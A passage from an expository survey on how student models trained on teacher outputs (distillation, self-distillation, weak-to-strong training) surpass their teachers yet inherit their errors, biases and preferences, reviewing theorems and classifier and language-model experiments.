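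The student in these theorems drops whatever it can't represent, including parts of the truth, which is why A appears in the formula. It doesn't identify flaws, so Charikar and colleagues seem to overstate the mechanism when they suggest that a superhuman model might learn from many people while "correctly identifying and discarding each of their flaws". A student flexible enough to draw any curve would copy the teacher's wiggles too and gain nothing. Greater capability helps here only if it comes as features that fit the truth better than they fit the teacher's mistakes.

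Unlabelled data can't show what a student has kept, just as it can't determine the best mixture of labels and answers. Someone who knows that the truth is a straight line can calculate the gain exactly, because the misfit is visible. But if the student's line has a slope of 3, the true slope might be 3, or it might be 2.5 and the student has inherited an error of 0.5. Li and Cai show that the number of labelled examples needed to choose between several teachers depends on the number of teachers, not on the number of features the student has. Their results assume squared error and a linear student, and all their experiments are simulations.

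### Strong directions, weak directions and blind spots

Most training keeps directions to varying degrees instead of keeping some entirely and dropping the rest. In the earlier example of repeated shrinkage, another round of self-distillation keeps 91% of a quirk in the strongest direction and 9% of one in the weakest. It also keeps 91% of the true signal in the strongest direction, so further rounds can't shrink the quirk there relative to the skill.

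Shrinkage can also hide an inherited error behind a perfect score. In another example from Li and Cai, the true answer is 1, and the student learns half of whatever its teacher reports. An accurate teacher's student therefore answers 0.5, while the student of a teacher that wrongly answers 2 gives the correct answer, 1. That answer includes half of the teacher's exaggeration, which can be seen only by comparing this student with the accurate teacher's student, in effect a control.

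Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study the same effect in stochastic gradient descent, the form of gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time. Their models are linear. The teacher learns from labelled examples, and then the student learns from the teacher's answers on new inputs. They derive an upper limit on the student's error, and one of its terms is the "propagated teacher error". In the directions that the student has learned so far, this term counts the teacher's error in full. In the weaker directions that the student hasn't reached, it multiplies the error by a small factor, 4δ², where δ is a number below one half. With δ at 0.1 the factor is 4%. (A smaller δ gives stronger damping but also moves more directions into the learned group, so it isn't a free choice.)

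This explains why a student can make less error than a noisy teacher. Suppose a task depends on only a few strong directions. A teacher trained on limited data makes random errors in all directions, and the student fully copies only the errors in directions it has learned. Wu and colleagues prove that with enough teacher-labelled examples such a student beats its teacher on average, including when the two have the same architecture. But as the student trains longer, it learns more directions and takes on more of the teacher's error. Its error is therefore lowest at some intermediate point in training, as their calculations for simulated tasks also show.

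In this theory, the student also inherits errors caused by features the teacher lacks. Suppose house prices depend on floor area and, separately, on distance from a park, and the teacher has no feature for the park. A student that has one will still learn to ignore it, because the teacher's prices never vary with it. Wu and colleagues prove that such a student stays worse by a fixed amount than one trained on true prices, however much teacher-labelled data it gets. Their guarantee that students beat their teachers assumes that the teacher isn't missing any such feature.

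### What varies between teachers

In the results so far, the student improves because it can't represent some errors or hasn't yet learned them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different condition, which requires neither a convex set of functions nor a student that can represent the truth. The condition involves training the same kind of teacher many times, with different data and random starting points, and training a student on each. If a student's answers match the average answer of all the teachers that could have produced it, its expected error is the teacher's expected error minus the expected misfit. If they don't match, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap.

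Using the earlier numbers, suppose every teacher has an error of 0.5, plus an error of +2 or −2 that depends on chance events in its training. A student that lands on the average keeps the 0.5 and loses the 2, so the squared error again falls from 4.25 to 0.25. The student could have represented both errors, but it loses the second because its training data don't show whether its teacher was a +2 or a −2. If they did, the average would be over teachers with the same error, and the student would keep it.

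Xu and colleagues fully work out the case of a very large student trained on fewer examples than the inputs have dimensions. With 60 examples for every 100 dimensions, the misfit is 40% of the variation between teachers, so the student has taken on the other 60%. More examples from the same teacher would raise that share.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen language models to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive. Some students learned from one weaker teacher, and others from the averaged predictions of several teachers trained on separate data. Averaging lowered the students' loss, mainly by reducing the variance, as the theory predicts. However, most of the loss was bias, and larger students had less bias than smaller ones with the same teachers. Either the larger students shed some of the error that their teachers shared, or the smaller students added bias of their own. The experiment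 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it had no control for any trait.

If this condition describes real training, averaging several teachers should remove quirks that arose by chance in one training run, but not quirks that all the teachers share from training on the same data in the same way.

### Removing a bias takes true answers

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, start from the observation that imitation preserves a teacher's bias, and change what the student learns from the teacher. In their method the teacher estimates the student's mistakes instead of supplying answers:

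1. The student makes predictions on a set of examples with true labels, and the method records how far off each prediction is.
2. The teacher trains to predict those errors.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on new, unlabelled inputs, and the student adjusts its predictions there to correct them.
4. The cycle repeats until the student stops changing.

Suppose the true answer is 10, and the teacher is biased so that its estimate of any quantity is only 80% of the true value. A student that imitates this teacher answers 8, however much data it has. Under the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error, and the student moves by that amount. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6. The next step takes it to 9.92. The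 teacher's bias stays the same, but it applies to a smaller error at each step.

For a class of kernel models, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the worst-case error of an imitating student stays above a fixed level however large the sample, even if the student's own penalty is tuned perfectly. With their method, the error falls towards zero as the sample grows, at the fastest rate any method could achieve with the same data.

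They then tested both methods on photographs in ten classes, using deliberately undersized teachers and pixelating or distorting the target images. Imitation gave a slightly lower loss when the degradation was mild, but the new method did better when it was heavier. For the distorted images, the new method's advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher. The experiment compared two kinds of student, so it doesn't show whether either outscored its teacher, and the only "trait" was the teacher's bias on the task itself.

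The method depends entirely on the first step, which needs true labels. It also retrains the teacher in every round, so a finished model that can only answer questions couldn't be the teacher.

### From errors to values

All of these theorems measure error as distance from the right answer, but a disposition usually has no right answer. If a teacher recommends Lisbon in 40% of its travel answers, there is no correct percentage to compare that with, so the student has no error to reduce. The same is true of how readily a model accepts harm in pursuit of a goal, at least until someone decides how readily it should.

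Part of the theory still applies, because the truth drops out when two students are compared. In the linear models of Li and Cai, training applies one fixed operation T to the teacher's answers, so

student − control student = T(teacher − control teacher)

This holds whether the difference between the teachers is a mistake, a preference or a habit of style. With the shares above, the student inherits 91% of a preference in the strongest direction and 9% of one in the weakest. It doesn't inherit a preference it can't represent. How much of a pattern passes through the filter depends on how strongly the student's features express it, not on whether the pattern is a value or whether that value is good.

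Values lack the correction that true labels provide for other errors. Many training recipes mix true labels with the teacher's answers. In the slope example, a target that is half label and half teacher cuts the inherited error from 0.5 to 0.25, and more weight on the labels would cut it further. The preference for Lisbon has no true label to mix in, so the teacher's answer is the whole target. The residual method also fails at its first step, because without a right answer there is no error to record. A developer who keeps adding labelled mathematics problems may raise the student's score far above the teacher's without changing the student's preference for Lisbon.

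I think this argument is sound for labels that score only the task, but it has limits.

People can and do write labels for values. Xu and colleagues also trained students to judge which replies were more harmless or more helpful. Measured against existing labels, the students scored about 93% to 97% on harmlessness and 66% to 71% on helpfulness. When such labels are used, the labellers' judgement counts as the truth in the theorems. Training can then bring a disposition closer to that judgement, including any leanings the labellers share, but only in the situations the labels cover.

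Some labels also contain more than the answer. A student trained on a human mathematician's worked solution learns from its tone and its way of handling doubt, neither of which is present in a bare number or an automatic check that the number is right.

The student also has dispositions of its own. In most of these theorems, an untrained student outputs zero, so a student that drops part of the teacher's pattern falls back to zero on that part. A language model would fall back to its earlier behavior instead. Li and Cai note that a student with a different starting point adds an offset to their formulas. That offset could work against the teacher's trait, or the student could already have the same trait.

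### What to expect of language models

Wu and colleagues defend their linear model by citing Malladi and colleagues (2023), who found that kernel regression approximately describes how language models change during fine-tuning. If that is right, some of the theory's qualitative predictions should also hold for fine-tuned language models.

The safest prediction is that a student can gain a lot in score and still fully inherit a trait from its teacher. The line with the wrong slope shows that this is possible. Traits that appear consistently across many answers should survive better than irregular ones, and longer training on a teacher's outputs should transfer more of them. Averaging several teachers should weaken the traits on which they differ, and adding task labels should widen the gap between what happens to skills and what happens to values. Any of these predictions could be false in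 a real model, and an experiment with a control student could show it.

The percentages in the example don't carry over to real language models. They come from strengths chosen for the example, and nobody has a list of a language model's directions that shows where a preference for Lisbon lies. Full fine-tuning also changes the features themselves, which the theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Li and Cai assume are fixed. A more capable student won't necessarily drop more of its teacher's quirks. A model that has read much of the internet can probably represent almost any human-like disposition, and if so, the filter would let most of the quirks through.

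Most of these theorems also apply only to the kind of inputs the student trained on, but dispositions often matter on other inputs. For example, a student that trains on its teacher's solutions to math problems may never see a question during training in which accepting harm is an option.

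## Experiments on classifiers: how closely better students copy their teachers

Image classifiers are well suited to testing these predictions because researchers can count both how often a student is right and how often it gives its teacher's answer. Most of the classic experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Their engineering is now mainly of historical interest, but they directly measured students that outscored their teachers, which many later studies don't.

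### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a teacher on labelled pictures until it stopped improving. They then trained a new network, with the same architecture but different random starting weights, to match the teacher's probabilities. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-100 test pictures that each network got wrong, for four sizes of an architecture called DenseNet. The last two columns come from tests described below.

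| Network size (parameters) | Teacher | Born-again student | Student with shuffled wrong answers | Student with weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

All four born-again students beat their teachers, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. On the easier CIFAR-10, only five of eight students did, and the other three were slightly worse than their teachers. When Furlanello and colleagues trained the smallest DenseNet student again from different starting weights, its error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%, so chance can shift the result of a single run by half the gain.

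Adding the true labels to the teacher's probabilities raised the students' error in all four sizes, for instance from 16.95% to 17.68%. Teachers on CIFAR usually classify all of their training pictures correctly, so their top answer there is almost always the true label. The students therefore had almost no wrong answers to copy in training. Anything else a student learns about its teacher has to come from the sizes of the probabilities.

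A student can also start with a better architecture than its teacher. Furlanello and colleagues trained the 16.1-million-parameter DenseNet on the outputs of a much weaker network with an error of 30.05%. The DenseNet's error was 24.93%, far lower than its teacher's but far higher than the 17.69% it reached when trained on labels alone. With a teacher at 20.88%, its error was 17.52%, slightly lower than with labels alone.

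Furlanello and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the teacher's output helps. In training, each class changes the student's weights in proportion to q − p, where q is the student's probability for the class and p is the target. A label sets p to 1 for the correct class. If a teacher gives the correct class of a dark photograph a probability of only 0.6, the change towards that class is smaller. Distillation might therefore help simply by making difficult pictures count less in training.

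To test this, they trained students on the true labels, weighting each picture by the teacher's highest probability for it. In another test, they kept the teacher's top answer and its probability but shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other classes. In the earlier BMW example, "carrot" might get the 24.5% that belonged to "garbage truck".

Averaged over the four sizes, the ordinary students improved on their teachers by 0.99 points, the students with shuffled probabilities by 0.38, and the students with weighted labels by 0.11. So a student can beat its teacher without learning which wrong answers the teacher finds plausible, but on these figures it loses about 60% of the gain. The test doesn't show that a student can improve without taking anything from its teacher, because the shuffled targets still include the teacher's confidence on every picture and how evenly it spreads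 the remaining probability. Furlanello and colleagues didn't look for inherited traits.

### More copying, less improvement

Stanton and colleagues measured how closely students like these copy their teachers. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-56 students outscored a teacher of the same architecture when the training set was small. The researchers then added up to 50,000 synthetic pictures to the training set, made by a generative network and labelled by the teacher. As the set grew, students agreed with the teacher more often on test pictures, and their accuracy fell towards the teacher's. Even with the largest set, they agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test pictures.

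When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, adding pictures raised the students' agreement with it and slightly raised their accuracy. The ensemble was more accurate than its students. Closer copying moves a student's accuracy towards its teacher's, so it helps a student that starts below its teacher but hurts one that starts above.

The same pattern appeared on larger collections and on text. On ImageNet, a single teacher scored 74.8% and its student 75.3%, while a student taught by five networks scored 75.6%, below its teacher's 76.7%. In a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, a single teacher scored 79.4% and its student 80.4%, while a student taught by five networks scored 81.2%, below its teacher's 82.2%.

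The ImageNet student could have made its gain by differing from its single teacher on only 0.5% of the pictures, but it differed on 14.5%. These figures imply that it corrected the teacher on at most 7.5% of the pictures, and if it corrected that many, it made new mistakes on 7%. It also repeated the teacher's exact wrong answer on between 10.7% and 17.7% of the pictures, which is 42% to 70% of the teacher's mistakes. Some of those pictures would fool any network, so this range is an upper limit on the errors the student copied.

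Stanton and colleagues traced much of the imperfect copying to the training procedure, which fails to find weights that match the teacher even on the training pictures. When they heavily rotated, flipped and recoloured those pictures, a self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of them. A lack of capacity can't explain the imperfect copying, since student and teacher had the same architecture.

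The student's starting weights could change how closely it copied the teacher. In a test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the researchers started students from a blend of random weights and the trained teacher's weights. With up to 25% of the teacher in the blend, students settled on a different solution and often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%.

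Giving students the same random starting weights as the teacher made no such difference. Those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test pictures, compared with 77.2% for students that started from unrelated weights, although their internal activations were slightly more like the teacher's.

### Exaggerated confidence

Nagarajan and colleagues looked at which way students depart from their teachers. For each picture, they calculated both models' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), for the class the teacher rated most likely. They fitted a line to the student's values against the teacher's. A perfect copy would give a slope of 1, and a steeper slope means the student exaggerates the differences in the teacher's confidence.

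Among the quarter of test pictures where the teacher was least confident, the slope was above 1 in all 18 of the paper's image experiments. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it was 1.22. At that slope, if both models are 50% confident in their answers on one picture and the teacher is 20% confident on another, the line predicts about 16% confidence for the student.

That student outscored its teacher by 74.55% to 72.52%. But the slope was also 1.22 for the ImageNet student that only tied with its teacher, so exaggeration alone doesn't make a student better. The pattern was weaker in language tasks. The researchers measured the slope where the teacher was most confident, and it was above 1 in seven of twelve language experiments. Only one of their six self-distilled language students beat its teacher.

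The pictures on which a student was less confident than its teacher were roughly the ones that at least one of them misclassified. The student corrected some of its teacher's mistakes and made some new ones. When Nagarajan and colleagues compared the probabilities given to the true class instead of the teacher's top prediction, much of this confidence gap disappeared. This suggests that students are mostly less confident than their teachers in the teachers' wrong answers.

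Part of this pattern may come from how the class was chosen. A network is more likely to overrate the class it rates highest, so a different network would tend to rate that class lower even without learning from the first. Each student is compared only with its own teacher, with no control student to show how large this effect is.

### Weaknesses, invariances and rare groups

Measuring agreement on ordinary test pictures can miss a trait, so Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for specific properties. They found that students can acquire their teacher's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify them. If the teacher was insensitive to changes in colour, its student also became less sensitive to them. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty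 (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, cite the same work as evidence that biases can transfer too. These results leave open whether a student that outscores its teacher picks up as much.

*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that a student can fail to pick up its teacher's resistance to adversarial examples even when distillation preserves accuracy. The paper's method, KDIGA, also trains the student to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the image. Students trained this way matched or exceeded their teacher's robustness, including when the two had quite different architectures. This is another case where a student can outdo its teacher in a property it learned from it, though here the property is robustness rather than accuracy.

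A planted error gives cleaner evidence of inheritance. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small language model as the teacher on text with every "the" changed to "tha". Its students learned to favour "tha" more than control students trained without the teacher's signal. The comparison isolates the teacher's influence on the error, but it doesn't address whether a student can outscore the teacher and still make the same error.

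Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, also found that distillation can raise a student's overall accuracy while lowering it for classes with few examples. They traced the drop in accuracy to errors in the teacher's probabilities, which the student copied and amplified. Suppose common classes make up 95% of a test. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84% on those classes and falls from 50% to 30% on the rare ones, overall accuracy still rises from 78.5% to 81.3%.

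The overall gain is measured against ordinary training, so it doesn't establish that the students beat their teachers. It does show that a student can score better overall while having a worse version of one of its teacher's faults. Lukasik and colleagues largely prevented this, while keeping the overall gain, by reducing the teacher's influence on groups where it was unreliable. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Lukasik's team found no similar loss of confidence in the true class on standard datasets, where the classes are balanced.

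### Whether debiasing survives

Many classifiers learn shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs, the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird. A network that relies on the background does well on most pictures but badly on water birds shown on land. Debiasing methods are meant to prevent this, for example by retraining the network's last layer on balanced data.

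Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested whether distillation preserves the effect of such methods. They used eight of them, and ordinary training, on two image datasets and two language datasets. For each method they trained a teacher, a student that learned from it, and a comparison model of the student's size with no teacher. They measured accuracy on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut fails, which for images was the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy.

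Students smaller than their teachers did worse, by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 points on data where the shortcut fails. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. With ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with the next size up widened the smallest student's gap between the two kinds of data from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

The most relevant cases are those in which the student and teacher were the same size, because those students often outscored their teachers on the ordinary test. The table gives the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points, averaged over the image experiments.

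| Size of both models | Ordinary test | Hardest group | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | +1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Small | +1.1 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Medium | +1.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Base | about +0.2 | −2.3 | 2.5 |
| Large | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

At four of the five sizes, the student beat its teacher on the ordinary test but did worse on the hardest group. So a student can surpass its teacher in the usual sense while relying more on a shortcut. The shrinkage theory may explain why. Another round of distillation favours strong patterns over weak ones, and a background that predicts the label in most training pictures is probably a strong pattern.

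The differences are small, though, and Cheng and colleagues ran each experiment only three times. The students also saw the same misleading pictures as their teachers, so separating the teacher's influence from that of the pictures would require a control student whose teacher didn't use the shortcut.

On the language datasets, when tested on examples where the shortcut fails, students scored within about a point of models of the same size that had no teacher. The students scored higher than those models on ordinary data, so the gap between their two scores was wider. A wider gap therefore doesn't mean that the student has become worse at the difficult cases.

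Cheng and colleagues also measured agreement outside the training distribution on the language datasets. Students of the largest teachers agreed with them more on ordinary data than on data where the shortcut fails, while the smallest students agreed with their teachers more on the data where it fails. In some cases, the student was right where its teacher was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that students may sometimes become less biased than their teachers. High agreement on an ordinary test therefore does not reliably predict whether the student will behave like its teacher elsewhere.

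The most effective remedy tested was training both models on data with fewer or more evenly balanced shortcuts, which cut the student's average shortfall where the shortcut fails from 7.3 to 5.4 points. Starting the student from the teacher's weights cut it only to 6.5.

### Fidelity after 2025

Newer work complicates the idea that students improve by copying less. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied how much data the student sees. They trained a teacher on a full dataset, then trained pairs of students of the same architecture on part of it. One student in each pair learned from the labels and the other from the teacher's probabilities. These were the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

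| Share of the data | Student trained on labels | Student trained on the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

The teacher is a network trained on all the labels, so its accuracy should be close to 74.4%. A student trained on 40% of the data roughly matches the teacher, and a student trained on all the data surpasses it.

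Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured how often each distilled student agreed with the teacher, then subtracted how often the student trained on labels did. This removes much of the agreement that comes from learning the same task, but not the agreement that comes from higher accuracy. The extra agreement rose with the gain in accuracy. They conclude that most of the benefit of distillation comes with closer alignment to the teacher, and that Stanton and colleagues' account needs revising.

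I think the two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Most students in the newer experiment had less data than their teacher and were still behind it, so copying it more closely would help them. Stanton and colleagues found that copying lowered accuracy where the student was already ahead. The newer correlation shows that a student needs its teacher's knowledge to catch up, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens afterward.

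The same experiment included students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, smoothing never added more than 0.6 points, while distillation added 25.5 when students had a tenth of the data. With all of the data, smoothing added 0.5 points and distillation added 2.1. Unlike most of the evidence for label smoothing as an explanation, this comparison includes a student that surpassed its teacher. Most of that student's gain seems to have required information from the teacher.

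Distilled image classifiers also became more like their teachers internally. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared which pictures each network represents as similar, and found that distilled students matched the teacher more closely than students trained on labels did, especially with little data. Distilled students that started from different random weights also resembled one another more. The teacher had apparently passed on some of its way of representing pictures, although the students saw only its final outputs. But in language models, distilled students were often less like the teacher internally than students trained on the text itself. The results from image classifiers are therefore weak evidence that language models inherit their teachers' representations.

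Ramesh and colleagues distilled Qwen and Llama language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger ones, and tested them on 19 sets of mathematics, common-sense and instruction-following tasks. They compared each student with the same model fine-tuned without a teacher. On mathematics, distillation improved the smallest Qwen student by about 10% over ordinary fine-tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter one by only 0.2%. These gains don't mean that the students outscored their larger teachers.

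Copying was measured by how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and by how much the wording of their reasoning overlapped. Distillation increased the overlap in wording, but students with more overlap weren't reliably more accurate. On two of the six mathematics tests, higher agreement on final answers was associated with lower scores.

This looks closer to what Stanton and colleagues found, but here the teachers were ahead of their students, so one would expect closer copying to help. The expected benefit may be missing because the correlations combine students that differ in size, teacher and training method. Larger students scored higher and also agreed less with their teachers after distillation, so size alone could hide a benefit from copying. Overlap in wording is also a crude measure of reasoning, since two solutions can use the same steps in different words.

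In other tests, Ramesh and colleagues found that the students depended heavily on the teacher's signal. When the researchers added strong random noise to the teacher's logits, one small student's average score on mathematics fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. Using a teacher that had not been fine-tuned for the task lowered a student's performance by as much as 40%. A student can therefore need its teacher's signal to learn a task and still reach its answers by different steps than the teacher.

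## Experiments with weak supervisors and stronger students

In the classifier experiments, the student was usually no larger than its teacher, but in weak-to-strong training it is more capable than its teacher, which researchers call the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of research with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of a human supervisor to study how people might train models more capable than themselves.

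### How much of the gap students recovered

Each of their experiments involves three models:

1. The supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on correct labels for some task.
2. The student is a large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels for new examples.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

The main result is the performance gap recovered:

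gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a small test on photographs, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%.

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. These are the results of plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels:

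| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every setting. They gained least on the third task. That task is the most closely related to values, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave as people want.

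### Repeated mistakes

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them, even though a larger model has more capacity to imitate. In a yes-or-no task, though, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, so repeating fewer mistakes is the same as being more accurate on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

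Goel and colleagues came closer to distinguishing mistakes copied from the supervisor from mistakes the student would have made anyway. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the same language tasks. They also trained the student models on correct labels to serve as ceiling models. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. They then looked at the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. The students answered 71.9% of these correctly and repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. Since the ceiling model could answer these questions, most of the repeated mistakes probably came from the supervisor's labels.

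Students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the ceiling model lacked. That is probably part of the reason, but a second ceiling model would also get some of these questions right, because separately trained models don't make exactly the same mistakes.

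Before training, the researchers also measured how much each student's mistakes overlapped with its supervisor's, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. Students gained less from training when the overlap was greater. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by mixing the student's own answers into its training targets:

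target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The "confidence loss" trains the student towards a weighted mix of its supervisor's answer and its own. The student's answer counts as a firm yes or no, and its weight, α, rises to 0.75 early in training for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student leans towards "no". The target for "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, so training pushes the student further towards its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few settings they were right more often than they agreed with the supervisor. The method helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the two models were close in size.

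This method replaces the supervisor's influence with the student's existing tendencies. That helps if the student's initial predictions are mostly right, but it would also strengthen any bias the student had before training.

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, as well as the number. In one test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the student's own features, so the student could easily reproduce their answers. These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were equally inaccurate, the students became much more accurate than the labels.

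Burns and colleagues also made the supervisor trivial to imitate by including its answer in every question. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. If so, the paper's main results are too optimistic about how many human errors such models would avoid.

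### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Random errors are easy to remove because they tend to cancel. Suppose several chess players each choose between a good move and a blunder, and each player blunders in 30% of positions. A model that plays the majority's choice blunders only when most of the players do. In the second column below, the players' blunders are independent. In the third, all the players blunder together in 10% of positions, and their blunders in the other positions are independent, at a rate that keeps each player's total at 30%.

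| Number of players | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 10.1% |

With 25 players, the majority does far better than any single player in both columns. But in the third column it still makes every shared blunder, and these account for 99% of its errors, compared with a third of each player's.

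Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that chess models can play better than the people whose games they learned from. They trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, teaching them to predict the next character in a game's written record. They left out players above a certain rating, then had the models play a chess engine. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500.

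The chess models surpassed the players they learned from only at a sampling temperature close to zero. At temperature 1, a model chooses each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best of those players, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from avoiding blunders in a small number of positions.

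A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, while stronger players share more of their weaknesses. The moves in this model's training games did vary less, in positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

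The experiments measured playing strength, not style, but low-temperature sampling would also exaggerate a habit that most players share. If 55% of players answer an opening with the same move, a model trained on their games will play that move almost every time at near-zero temperature. It can outplay all of its teachers and still show their most common habit more consistently than they do as a group.

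Combining several AI supervisors may also cancel out fewer errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### When the student trains too long

A student can also correct the errors of a single supervisor, at least for a while. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a supervisor network that can learn easy features but is too simple to learn hard ones. In their simulation, 40% of examples have only easy features, 30% have both kinds and 30% have only hard features. The supervisor labels the first two groups correctly and guesses on the third, so it should be right about 85% of the time, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%.

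The student learns the hard features from examples that contain both easy and hard features, because the supervisor labels those correctly. Of every 100 examples, 60 contain a hard feature, and about 45 of these have the right label. With 20,000 examples, the student reached nearly perfect accuracy on new data early in training, while it still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels.

The student's accuracy then fell. Once the student fits the correctly labelled examples, they have little further effect on its weights, and the wrong labels drive most of the remaining changes. Oh and colleagues saw students fall back to about the supervisor's accuracy, or even below it. They prove that the early improvement happens, but they only observed the later decline and explain it informally. So a student can be free of its supervisor's blind spot at one point in training and have it again later.

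Stopping early isn't always necessary. With 2,000 examples, the student beat its supervisor even after fitting every label, while with 75 it never did much better than the supervisor. Oh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with altered pictures of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 pictures, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. In some cases, repeated runs varied by more than these differences, so the digit results are weak support.

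Burns and colleagues saw overtraining in language models too. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then dropped during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on predicting preferred replies. But finding the peak requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to work without. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, based on limits it derives for the student's error. It derives similar limits for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and concludes that a well-calibrated student needs a well-calibrated supervisor.

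### A supervisor that relies on a shortcut

A supervisor with a blind spot guesses, so its errors partly cancel, but the errors of a supervisor that relies on a shortcut are all in the same direction. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, using Waterbirds and similar datasets. In Waterbirds, the minority group is the pictures whose background doesn't match the bird.

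Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, b its share of the pictures that the supervisor labels for the student, and t its share of the test. In the simplest case of their theory, the shortcut adds these amounts to the two models' errors:

supervisor: c × (t − a)²  student: c × (b − a)²

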